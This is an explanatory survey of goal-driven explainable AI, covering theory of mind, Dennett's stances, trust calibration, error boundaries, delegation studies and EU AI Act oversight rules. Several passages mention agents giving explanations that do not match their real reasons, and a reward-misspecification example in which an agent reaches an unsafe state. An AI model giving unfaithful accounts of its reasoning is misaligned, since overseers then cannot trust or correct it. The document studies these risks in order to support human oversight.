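# Goal-driven explainable AI: explanations that help people understand what an agent wants, believes and can do

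## What goal-driven explanation is and how it differs from explaining a prediction

Explainable artificial intelligence research tries to make the outputs and actions of AI systems understandable to people. Most of its methods explain a single output of a trained model, such as why a network labelled a photograph "dog". These data-driven explanations describe how the input data led the model to that output. Goal-driven explainable AI explains the behaviour of agents, which are systems that choose a sequence of actions in an environment in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot that carries parcels, a program that plays a game or a language model that books flights. A goal-driven explanation accounts for an agent's behaviour in terms of its goals, beliefs, plans and limits, and is addressed to the person who works with the agent.

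Suppose a delivery robot in a hospital has to bring a parcel to a ward, and at a junction it turns into the longer of two corridors. A nurse waiting for the parcel wants to know why. The robot's makers could show her a heat map over its camera image, with the pixels that most influenced the turn in red. She sees a red patch on a cleaning trolley halfway down the short corridor and can gather that the trolley influenced the turn, but not whether the robot took it for an obstacle, a person to avoid or a landmark. The map also doesn't show the delivery deadline, because the deadline was never in the image.

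Now suppose the robot's screen shows the sentence "I believe the short corridor is blocked, and I must arrive by noon." The nurse can correct the belief if she knows there is room to pass the trolley, and she can change the deadline if noon no longer matters. She can also guess what the robot will do tomorrow, when the corridor is clear.

The sentence doesn't show whether the robot's vision mistook a shadow for a trolley, so an engineer who has to repair that fault would prefer the heat map. It also may not be faithful, meaning that it may not report what actually produced the behaviour. The robot could display the same sentence after choosing its route for reasons other than this belief and this deadline.

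### The definition and the claims attached to it

*Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019), a systematic literature review, defines goal-driven explainable AI as research that aims to build agents and robots "capable of explaining their behavior to a lay user". Later work repeats this definition. According to the review, explanations help the user build a theory of mind of the agent, which means attributing beliefs, goals and intentions to it and predicting its behaviour from them. This improves collaboration and prompts the user to understand the agent's capabilities and limits. That understanding improves trust and safety and averts failures, because people who lack a suitable mental model of an agent may fail in their dealings with it. A mental model is the user's whole working picture of the agent, including what it can do and where it goes wrong.

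Only the opening clause is a definition. The rest is a series of causal claims, any of which could be false. An explanation may not improve a user's understanding if it is obscurely worded or untrue. A user may also know exactly what the robot believes and wants on this occasion but have no idea how often its beliefs are wrong, which is a large part of knowing its limits. The claim about trust is the most problematic. If the robot misjudges one corridor in three, a user who trusts it more is worse off, so the goal should be calibrated trust, which is high where the agent is reliable and low where it is not. Finally, the fact that people without a good mental model get into trouble does not show that an explanation will give them one.

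In *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork*, Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2023) ran an online experiment in which 60 people did a search-and-rescue task with artificial teammates. One agent varied its explanations at random, while three others adapted them to the person's workload, performance or trust. The adapted explanations could raise people's satisfaction and their trust in the agent, but they could also lower performance. The experiment is too small to support broad conclusions about personalisation, but it does show that a rise in trust doesn't necessarily mean better teamwork.

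### Where the two kinds of explanation part

The table sets out the usual differences. They are tendencies, and the entries on audience in particular have plenty of exceptions.

| | Data-driven explanation | Goal-driven explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One output of a trained model | A course of action, or one action as a part of it |
| Usual audience | Someone who checks the model, often a specialist | The person who works with the agent, often a layperson |
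| Time span | One input and one output | Earlier decisions, the current plan and what the agent will do next |
| Typical question | Which features of the input led to this output? | What is the agent trying to do, and why in this way? |
| Test of success | The account matches the model's computation | The user can predict what the agent will do and where it will fail |

Much of the difference between explaining a prediction and explaining an agent's behaviour lies in the span of time the explanation covers. The field's other name, "explainable agency", comes from *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017), and Anjomshoae and colleagues treat it as a synonym. The paper's leading example is a robot that plans and carries out a military mission with little or no human contact, then answers a supervisor's questions in a debriefing. Such an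 agent needs four abilities. It must explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it rejected and what it expected of each. It must report which actions it carried out, at a suitable level of detail. It must explain how events departed from the plan, if they did, and how it adapted. It must also give these explanations in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that are familiar to people.

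Langley and colleagues judged this far harder than explaining individual choices as they arise, as a film recommender might do. One reason is that a robot explaining why it gave up a route an hour ago needs a record of the options it had then and the values it put on them, whereas an engineer can draw a heat map with just the model and the input. Langley and colleagues therefore list this kind of episodic memory among the parts an explainable agent must have.

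*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares explaining a prediction with explaining an agent's run. It describes an ordinary predictor as a fixed mapping, *y = f(x)*, and a run as a trajectory, *τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)*, where *s* is the agent's internal state at each step, *a* its action and *o* what it then observes. The researchers tested SHAP and LIME, two standard methods that score each input feature by its influence on the output. On a classification task, the methods ranked features consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean the same order every time. On runs of language-model agents, they could show which broad aspects of behaviour were associated with success across many runs, but could not reliably show what had gone wrong in a particular run. The researchers then had a language model check the log of each run against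 a list of requirements, without telling it whether the run had succeeded. Inconsistent tracking of the state of the task was 2.7 times as common in failed runs and was associated with a 49% lower probability of success.

This is good support for treating the trajectory as the thing to explain, but it is less relevant to what different audiences need. A list of the requirements a run violated helps someone debugging the agent, but a passenger whose booking went wrong would need a different explanation.

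In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two senses of "why". "Why are planets spherical?" is a "how come" question, which physics can answer, while "Why are ball bearings spherical?" is a "what for" question, and its answer cites somebody's purpose. Miller compares a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders with one that plans a robot's rescue mission. People can ask both kinds of question about both programs, but Miller expects questions about goals to be more common for the rescue robot because it has several, such as searching, taking pictures, delivering first-aid packages and returning to refuel.

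Langley and colleagues proposed judging an explanation's success by ratings of clarity and trust and, more objectively, by whether people who have dealt with the agent can predict its behaviour in future situations. A simulation test measures this by having people predict what the agent will do, with and without the explanation.

### Why people explain a machine by its beliefs

The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term "theory of mind" in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have one. People do, and they apply it even to moving shapes. In a 1944 experiment that Miller recounts, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen. When asked what they saw, viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities.

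Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explains why this habit can be sensible. He describes three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a chess computer will do. Someone taking the physical stance works from the state of the computer's parts and the laws of nature. Someone taking the design stance works from knowledge of its program and assumes that every part functions as it should. Someone taking the intentional stance ascribes information and goals to the computer and works out the most rational move given that information and those goals. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and that an opponent's best hope was to ask what the best move would be.

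Dennett justifies ascribing beliefs to the computer by how well this predicts its behaviour, without claiming that it really has them. People can change stance with their role. He assigns the intentional stance to the computer's opponent, the design stance to the person redesigning it and the physical stance to the person repairing it. In the hospital, likewise, the nurse needs the sentence about the blocked corridor, and the engineer needs to know what the vision network responded to.

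One obvious objection is that this view attributes beliefs too readily. On Dennett's view, even a thermostat closes the switch because it perceives that the room is below 65 degrees, wants it to be at 65 and thinks that closing the switch will help. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a condition that would limit the stance to cases where it adds something. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. Saying "it wants food" shows what these episodes have in common, which a physiological description is unlikely to do. By the same test, if the robot reaches the ward by whatever route is open, takes the lift when the ramp is closed and waits for someone to open a door, then "it wants to deliver the parcel" shows how behaviour that otherwise looks unrelated is connected. If the robot merely turns left whenever it sees something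 yellow, talk of goals adds nothing to that rule.

Anjomshoae and colleagues argue that when an agent does not explain its behaviour, the user makes up an explanation, which may not match what happened inside the agent. The nurse may decide that the robot is lost, or that it avoids crowds, and will treat it accordingly from then on.

According to Dennett, when an intentional prediction fails, we first suppose that the other party lacked some information or had different goals, and only later question its overall rationality. A user who watches a faulty robot is therefore likely to think that it must have seen something. Dennett also holds that intentional predictions are vulnerable to weaknesses in the design, and that we can predict a breakdown only from the physical stance. These points are an argument for goal-driven explanation, because the story users invent for themselves may be wrong.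 They are also a reason for caution, because an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals encourages users to take the intentional stance, from which a malfunction is hardest to see.

### What people expect to hear

If users are going to treat the agent as having reasons, it helps to know how people explain behaviour to each other. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on this from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and complained that most designers of explainable systems had relied on their own intuitions.

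He found that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't mention the alternative (the "foil"). The nurse wants to know why the robot took the long corridor *rather than the short one*. This can make the robot's task easier, since it only has to explain why it chose one route over the other, not why it is moving at all. But if the robot guesses the wrong foil, it can fail to answer the question. If the nurse had expected a human porter, for example, an explanation about corridors wouldn't tell her what she wanted to know.

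Explanations are also selective. An event has many causes, and people pick one or two of them, with biases that psychologists have studied. The robot's map, its battery level and the width of its wheels all contributed to the turn, but the nurse would not want the full list. People also find explanations unsatisfying when they cite probabilities without an underlying cause.

Finally, explanations are social. The explainer passes knowledge to a listener in something like a conversation, and shapes the explanation to what the listener already believes. Miller describes an experiment in which participants explained why a boy had assaulted someone at school. They gave different causes to a listener who already knew about the boy's character than to one who already knew how the fight came about.

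According to work by the psychologist Bertram Malle that Miller reviews, people also distinguish between reasons and causes. We ask for someone's reasons for choosing a book, but for the causes of their falling over. Similarly, a robot's detour calls for a reason, such as wanting to arrive by noon. That would be an odd explanation for why the same robot drove into a wall, which calls for a cause.

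Nearly all of this evidence is about how people explain other people's behavior. It is reasonable to infer that users want the same from machines, and people's habit of ascribing minds to triangles supports this, but the experiments don't establish it. Selecting causes can also make an explanation less faithful. A designer who cuts twenty causes down to the one that the nurse finds natural makes the explanation easier to understand but hides the other nineteen from her.

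### The user's theory and the agent's theory

Explanation is social, so it involves two theories of mind. The 2019 definition concerns the user's theory of the agent, which here is what the nurse thinks the robot believes and wants. To choose its words well, the robot also needs some model of what the nurse believes and wants. Researchers use "theory of mind" for both, which causes a fair amount of confusion.

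Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, work out the side of the explainer. In their example Mary, Bob and Tom share a house with a hole in the roof, and one morning the floor is wet. Bob knows about the hole but slept through the rain, so Mary explains the floor to him by saying that it rained. Tom noticed the rain but has been away and doesn't know about the hole, so she tells him about the hole. The fact is the same and the explanations differ, because each housemate lacks a different piece. In their notation, a statement *α* explains a fact *β* to person *i* if

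*e ⊨ [α]ᵢ (Bᵢβ ∧ ¬Bᵢ⊥)*

Here *e* stands for what everyone involved currently believes, *[α]ᵢ* for the revision that *i* makes on accepting *α*, *Bᵢ* for "*i* believes that", and *⊥* for a contradiction. In words, after *i* accepts *α*, *i* believes *β* and *i*'s beliefs are consistent.

Because the definition works by revising beliefs, an explanation may contradict what the listener believed before, as "the corridor is blocked" does for a nurse who thought it was clear. Mary can only act on her own beliefs about Bob's beliefs, so even a true explanation may fail if she is wrong about what he knows. The formula does not require *α* to be true. A false statement would satisfy it if it made the detour unsurprising to the nurse, so a separate check on faithfulness is necessary.

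Researchers have rarely checked whether what a robot shows its users matches its internal reasoning. In *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025) propose treating theory of mind in robotics as a form of explainable AI and holding it to the same standards. They scored eight studies from 2020 to 2025 against seven criteria. All eight tested their robots or systems with people, and two had at least 100 participants. None reported how many interactions succeeded or failed, and none examined whether what the user saw matched the robot's internal reasoning.

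The scoring was crude, since any evaluation with people counted as a check on whether the explanations were plausible. The sample is also small and mixes studies of how people interpret robots with studies that build robots to interpret people. But this kind of crude scoring makes a criterion easier to meet, so it is hard to attribute the fidelity result, where none of the eight studies met the criterion, to strict scoring.

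### From producing an explanation to understanding it

Researchers divide explanation into three phases. In explanation generation, the system determines why it acted, for example by retrieving the goal and belief its planner relied on. In explanation communication, it selects what to tell the user and in what form, such as text, speech, a picture or a coloured light. Explanation reception concerns how well the user understands the explanation. Anjomshoae and colleagues add a loop from reception back to generation, because one exchange is often not enough.

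Their review shows how unevenly the field had covered these phases. They collected 303 papers and kept 62, all from the decade to 2018. To qualify, a paper had to present an agent that communicates an explanation explicitly, which ruled out work on robots that avoid the need for one by acting as people expect. Of the 62 papers, 39 drew on no psychological or social theory of explanation, and only about 16% adapted the explanation to the user. No evaluation appeared in 32% of the papers, while 59% reported a user study and 9% relied on computed measures. The user studies examined how useful and natural people found the explanations, not whether people could then predict the robot. The reviewed papers therefore gave little support to the chain from explanation to safety that Anjomshoae and colleagues set out.

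Sado, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Goal-driven Agents and Robots*, reviewed work from 2016 to 2020 and restated the definition almost unchanged. They also classified agents by how they work. Deliberative agents plan with a model of the world, and many have explicit stores of beliefs and goals from which a program can read off a reason. Reactive agents respond to each situation without such a model, and hybrid agents combine the two approaches. Sado and colleagues count agents that learn by deep reinforcement learning without a model of their environment as reactive, and these agents are hard to fit into the division between goals and data.

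### An agent that is also a trained network

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Its reward is the number it is trained to maximise over time. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes a given action now.

If the delivery robot learned its job this way, its policy is a neural network that takes in a camera image, the time and the destination, and outputs a movement. Each turn the robot makes is then an output like a prediction, so every data-driven method applies to it. But training has also shaped the network to deliver parcels on time, and anyone watching the robot sees something pursuing a goal, so it belongs on both sides of the table.

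Goal-driven explanation becomes harder here because the network need not contain anything that corresponds to the sentence "the short corridor is blocked". Q-values are available in many such systems, and might be 8 for the long corridor and 3 for the short one. They show which route the robot rated higher, but not what about the short corridor lowered its estimate. Miller suggests giving the agent a separate, more abstract model of its own decisions, built for explanation. He acknowledges that this model may only approximate the original. The user would then be learning about the approximation, and someone would have to find out how far it departs from the policy.

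The 2019 review excluded work on interpreting machine-learning models but included goal-driven agents that use reinforcement learning to update what they know about the user or the environment. That seems right, since a single conversation can call for both kinds of explanation. The nurse might ask why the robot took the long corridor and learn that it believes the short one is blocked. If she then asks why it believes that, a heat map highlighting a shadow would be a good answer.

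The division still separates the question of whether an explanation matches a system's computation from the question of whether it helps people predict what the system will do, and each needs its own test. A heat map can match the network's computation exactly without enabling the nurse to say which way the robot will turn tomorrow. The sentence about noon can let her predict every turn this week even if it is false of the network, but her predictions will hold only until the robot meets a situation where its real reasons and the stated ones would lead to different actions. Passing one test doesn't show that an explanation would pass the other, so researchers have to run a simulation test with users and also look inside the network to check that the explanation matches the computation.

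## How the user's picture of an agent affects trust and safety

A wrong picture of the robot does no harm until the nurse acts on it. Suppose she believes it handles crowds well. She expects it to get through the lobby at visiting time, so she gives it an urgent blood sample instead of carrying the sample herself, and the robot waits behind visitors for ten minutes. Her mental model led to an expectation about this trip, the expectation led to reliance (what she actually did with the robot), and the reliance led to the outcome. An explanation has to work through the same steps to make anyone safer, and it can fail at each of them. She may learn that the robot handles crowds badly but forget that it is visiting time, or she may expect trouble and send the robot anyway because no porter is free.

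### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is how well an agent does its job under the conditions in which people use it. Trust is the user's willingness to count on the agent when it might fail. Reliance is the user's behaviour, such as accepting, checking, overriding or delegating. A nurse who sends a delivery robot because no porter is free relies on it without trusting it. A colleague may trust the robot but never use it because her ward is next to the laboratory. Predicting how either of them behaves from a trust questionnaire would give the wrong result.

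People can rely on automation too much or too little. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse", which can lead people to monitor automation badly or make biased decisions. Giving the robot the blood sample at visiting time is an example. Disuse is the opposite failure, in which people "reject the capabilities of automation" (Lee and See, *Trust in Automation*, 2004), such as by carrying every parcel by hand because the robot once got stuck.

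Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for the user to understand fully. On this view, trust makes up for what is missing from the user's mental model. For example, the more a nurse knows about where a robot fails, the less she has to depend on a general feeling about it.

*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) traces the idea of calibrated trust to Muir's 1987 work and adds that such trust shows in the absence of misuse and disuse. This is too simple, because Parasuraman and Riley found that mental workload and risk also influence whether people use automation. A tired operator with well-calibrated trust may still fail to check. It also matters whether trust matches the system's average performance or its performance in the situation at hand, and the difference is large.

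### Why the average is not enough

A hypothetical agent that drives a delivery van makes the right decision 98% of the time in clear weather and 40% of the time in fog, which accounts for 10% of decisions. Its human supervisor is right 80% of the time in any weather.

| Strategy | Right in clear weather | Right in fog | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always delegate | 98% | 40% | 92.2% |
| Never delegate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
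| Delegate except in fog | 98% | 80% | 96.2% |

The first overall figure is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.922, and the last is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.962. A supervisor who delegates a fraction *p* of decisions regardless of the weather will be right in 0.80 + 0.122*p* of cases, or at most 92.2%. No uniform level of trust can therefore match the 96.2% that a supervisor can reach by knowing about the fog.

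Matching trust to an agent's average accuracy can make decisions slightly worse. If someone hears that the agent is right about 92% of the time and lets it decide in a random 92% of cases, 91.2% of the decisions are right, compared with about 92% if the agent decided every case.

The general rule is to delegate wherever the agent is more accurate than the human. That gives an overall accuracy of

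*Σ P(w) · max(a(w), h(w))*

where *P(w)* is how often situation *w* occurs, and *a(w)* and *h(w)* are the agent's and the human's accuracy in it. The formula treats all mistakes as equally costly, which real mistakes rarely are. It also shows that the supervisor needs a picture of her own limits. If fog cut her accuracy to 40% as well, she would gain nothing by taking over.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines a system's error boundary as a function *f(x, h(x)) → {T, F}*, which gives, for each input *x*, whether the system's output *h(x)* is correct. The user's mental model of this boundary is another function, *m(x′) → {T, F}*, where *x′* contains only the features that the user can see.

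A roughly correct idea of when the agent becomes less reliable may not help much. If the supervisor recognises fog only half the time, the team is right 94.2% of the time. If she always recognises fog but also takes over in another 20% of decisions, when the sky is only grey and the agent is as reliable as usual, the team is right 92.6% of the time, which is barely better than always delegating.

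### Which error boundaries people can learn

Bansal and colleagues tested how people learn such boundaries in a game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. Objects of various shapes, colours and sizes passed along an assembly line, and an AI system called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. The worker could accept the recommendation or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice lost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers made up the rule for defects at random so that workers could not learn the task itself and could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

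On average, workers came closer to the best possible play as the rounds went on. One worker's Marvin was wrong about every small circle. She first learned to override it on small red circles. After losing money on small blue ones, she learned to override those too. She made one more mistake on a red one, then stopped trusting Marvin on small circles of any colour. Most of her mistakes came before round 45.

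The researchers varied how parsimonious and how stochastic the boundary was. A parsimonious boundary is simple to state, such as "wrong on red squares", and a less parsimonious one adds a clause, such as "or on small circles". A stochastic boundary doesn't separate errors cleanly from successes. Teams scored lower when the boundary had two clauses than when it had one, and generally scored lower the more visible features the objects had. Two systems with the same accuracy can therefore differ in how well teams perform with them.

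Workers also found stochastic errors harder to learn. When Marvin was always right outside the error region but only sometimes wrong inside it, workers still improved, though more slowly. When it was wrong 85% of the time inside the region and 15% of the time outside it, the share of workers choosing the best action stayed close to half. The payoffs may partly explain this. Accepting advice outside the region was worth only 1 cent on average, down from 4 cents, so a cautious worker had little reason to accept it even if she knew the pattern.

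This evidence is from 2019, with 25 workers per condition. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam, which probably makes the learning look better than it was. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little research has yet compared how different patterns of AI error affect teams.

A boundary can also look stochastic because the user can't see the feature that determines it. If the van makes errors when a sensor is wet, and fog is only one of several things that make it wet, this regular fault will look random to the supervisor. Telling her about the sensor and showing her its state would give her a simple rule for predicting the errors. An explanation like this could improve safety without changing the agent.

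### Following a robot that has already failed

A 2016 experiment suggests that seeing an agent fail doesn't always change what people do. In the study, reported in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?*, Paul Robinette and colleagues asked 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to follow a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled there twice. Later the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

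In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up tests, some participants were told that the robot had broken down, but people questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The researchers had expected the opposite, because people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. They suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Participants may instead have misjudged the robot's error boundary. Someone could reasonably think that a robot that gets lost looking for a meeting room has still been programmed with the fire exits. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it recorded what people did but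 not what they expected the robot to do. It does show that people can continue to rely heavily on a robot after seeing it fail, at least for a short time and in a small group of mostly young people.

### Telling people where a system is weak

People who are slow to discover an error boundary could be told about it. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this with 272 people, who judged from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000. They received advice from a classifier that was 80% accurate. The researchers trained a decision tree (a model that sorts cases by a series of simple questions) to predict where the classifier would be right or wrong. They used the tree to group similar cases, and showed some participants the classifier's accuracy for the group that included the person they were judging.

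| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction, the overall accuracy and the accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without advice. They also did slightly better than the classifier alone, which would have scored exactly 80%. Showing the overall accuracy figure helped very little, as the fog example would suggest, since it gives the user no way to tell one case from another.

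The researchers gave half of the classifier's errors a low number as a warning and the other half a misleadingly high one. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw these case-by-case numbers followed it less often than people who saw only the prediction if the number was low, and more often if it was high. They seem to have learned to follow the number more than they learned where the classifier fails. Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ between groups.

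*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested how different introductions to an AI system affect people's trust in its predictions. Each of 418 people in the UK received one of five introductions to a system that assesses photographs of skin lesions for melanoma. The first group saw no example predictions, the second saw two confident ones, the third saw two unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and was told that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction. Everyone then rated their trust in 15 predictions, each shown with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map.

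Only disclosing limitations reliably affected calibration, and only in the case-by-case ratings. The effect appeared mainly in comparison with the group that saw no examples, and on only three of the six performance measures that the researchers used as benchmarks for trust. Disclosure also raised average trust from 0.67 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system was accurate enough that higher trust could be better calibrated, but designers shouldn't assume that admitting a weakness will make users more careful.

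Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which may be because participants never learned whether a prediction was correct. Bansal's workers, who got better with practice, saw the result of every decision. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration by comparing each person's average ratings with the system's performance over a set of cases, so a person could do well without knowing which lesions the system gets wrong. The ratings of trust and trustworthiness may not have captured distinct ideas, since they correlated at 0.93.

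### Deciding before the agent acts

In the studies so far, users saw the system's advice before deciding whether to follow it. With an agent, people often have to decide whether to let it act before they see what it will do. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both decisions with the same people. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed nine teams and played 24 matches alongside 16 AI agents built on language models. The players made 387 decisions about delegation and 1,440 about whether to adopt an answer they had seen.

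In the delegation rounds, an AI teammate could answer a question on its own once it was confident enough, and a wrong answer cost the team points. The humans could mute it for the rest of the game. They muted more often after it did badly and on topics where AI tended to struggle, such as music and spatial reasoning, which suggests they used the topic as a rough error boundary. Eight of the nine teams did better by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates on, and these teams captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight.

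Their timing was poor, though. Only 9% of mutings came at the best moment. Another 73% came too late, often after the AI had already lost points, and 18% came too early. The early mutings missed the best moment by more, an average of 9.8 questions in a game of 20. These figures are estimates, since nobody can know whether a human would have answered a question that the AI spoiled with an early wrong guess. The mute button also silenced the AI for the rest of the game, when players might have preferred to silence it only on music questions.

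When the teams could see the answers first, their accuracy rose from 42.8% for their own initial guesses to 81.7% after they looked at answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AI teammates. That is higher than the 77.6% they would have reached by always picking the better of the two AI answers. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time. When the AI teammates disagreed, the teams' rate of choosing correctly rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds.

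Agreement from an AI teammate misled players more than anything else. When one teammate repeated the players' wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, players failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Confidence scores helped little, and decisions based on them were right only 52.3% of the time. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or echoed the question's wording, although coherent reasoning was a better sign of a correct answer. These results suggest that an explanation can gain people's trust without helping them understand.

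### How far this carries over to agents

Most of these studies tested systems that advise people. Marvin was a simulated classifier, while the income and skin-lesion systems were real classifiers. Each gave a single recommendation that a person could accept or reject. The quiz agents went through several steps internally but produced one short answer, which was easy to mark right or wrong. The evacuation robot led people through a building, but a person was steering it.

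The arithmetic of the fog example applies unchanged to agents, as does the finding that people rely on whatever signal they have, good or bad. The findings about learning are less likely to transfer, because an adviser's user sees every output before acting on it, while an agent may act many times between checks. If an agent is right at 98% of steps and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete a 20-step task without error only about 67% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. When the task fails, the user learns that it failed but not which step was to blame. The agent's early choices also affect the conditions it meets later. For example, a van may choose a route that takes it into fog.

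Current language-model agents also have rather stochastic boundaries. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on 15 models five times on each task and found that they often solved a task on one run and failed it on another. In recent models, the agents' stated confidence had come closer to their average success rate, but on one of the two benchmarks it had become no better at separating successes from failures. An agent in the fog example that always reports 92% confidence would have the same problem, because a number that is right on average but never changes can't help the user decide when to take over.

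### Setting the wrong objective

A wrong picture of the agent can do damage before the agent acts, because people also use that picture to decide what to ask for. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives an example with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor confuses the two and rewards the agent for pressing the switch she believes is safe. The agent does exactly what earns the reward and ends up in the unsafe state.

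They formalise this with two models of the task: *D^H*, which contains the human's beliefs about the agent and what its actions do, and *D^R*, which describes what the agent can actually do. The human has expectations about how often the agent should visit certain states. For example, "never enter state *s*" means the visiting frequency of *s* must be 0. A reward function is human-sufficient if every policy the human thinks the agent might choose would meet all of her expectations in *D^H*. It is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for the agent in *D^R* would violate at least one expectation.

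Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that in some cases no reward function is both human-sufficient and correctly specified. In the switch example, any reward function that looks right to the supervisor makes the agent press the wrong switch.

The proof depends on how she can state her wishes. Rewards attach to actions, and the agent can't act after it reaches an end state, so she can only reward pressing a switch. If she could reward reaching the safe state itself, the agent would find the right switch despite her confusion. That is a good reason to specify outcomes where possible, but doing so wouldn't solve the whole problem, because people also leave out things they think can't happen. A nurse who believes the robot can't open doors won't think to forbid it from entering the operating theatre.

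In the proposed remedy, the agent works backwards from the reward to the expectations behind it. It first computes which policies would be optimal if the human's beliefs were true. States that none of these policies visit might be forbidden, and states that all of them visit might be goals. The agent then looks for a policy that avoids the possibly forbidden states and visits the possible goals in the real task. If it can't find one, it asks the human about the states that cause the conflict.

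In five kinds of simulated grid world, this took between about 1 and 14 questions on average. A simplified version of an existing method, which tries to infer a single true reward, violated at least one expectation in almost every setting. But no people took part. The simulation answered the questions perfectly, and the agent had full access to the human's beliefs, which are hard to know in practice. The theorem is therefore more persuasive than the test of the remedy. It shows that correcting the reward may be hopeless while the user's picture of the agent is wrong.

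### Taking over at the wrong moment

The user's picture of an agent also matters while the agent is running. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) studies a person who watches an agent and can take over at any time. Each takeover lasts for a fixed number of steps and has a cost, so it is worthwhile only if the human would gain more than that cost by acting in the agent's place.

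This makes the supervisor's job harder than the fog example suggests. Suppose a takeover of the van lasts for 10 decisions. On average, the human makes 0.40 more correct decisions than the agent for each decision in fog (0.80 − 0.40) and 0.18 fewer for each one in clear weather (0.98 − 0.80). Even if taking over has no other drawback, the fog has to last for at least 4 of the 10 decisions for the takeover to improve the team's results. A supervisor who knows exactly where the agent fails will still make the team worse by taking over for every brief patch of fog.

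Menkes and colleagues tested whether people could learn when to intervene by watching short recordings of the agent. They built a simulated car that drove well in three lanes of a motorway and badly in the leftmost one, where it could only accelerate or only slow down. Each of the 160 participants watched five recorded episodes. Some saw episodes that an algorithm had chosen because another program could learn from them to predict the car's actions well. Others saw episodes that scored worse on this measure. The participants then saw pairs of paused driving scenes and chose the one in each pair where they would take over.

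People who had seen the better selection chose more accurately (*p* = 0.02). This result is more relevant to agents than most of the evidence on advisers, because the fault was in how the agent behaved over time and participants had to anticipate it. However, the study tested recognition, with five scored questions per person and one artificial fault. Participants did not have to notice the problem in real time or take control.

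### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act legally requires a version of this understanding. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system.

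Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the rules for most high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI built into certain regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Article 14 explicitly covers misuse but does less to prevent disuse, since an overseer who overrides a good system too often would still satisfy most of it. It also doesn't set a test of whether overseers understand a system's limits. The skin-lesion study gives little reason to think that listing the system's known weaknesses in the training material would be enough. Providers would get better evidence by showing overseers a range of situations, including some in which the system fails, and checking whether they can predict which ones those are.

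## Explaining actions by the agent's beliefs and goals

The most direct way to build an agent that can explain its actions by its beliefs and goals is to have it choose actions based on those beliefs and goals. Programmers do this with the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, which grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's work in the 1980s on how people plan. In a BDI program, beliefs are statements the program currently treats as true, desires are outcomes it could pursue, and intentions are the plans it has committed to.

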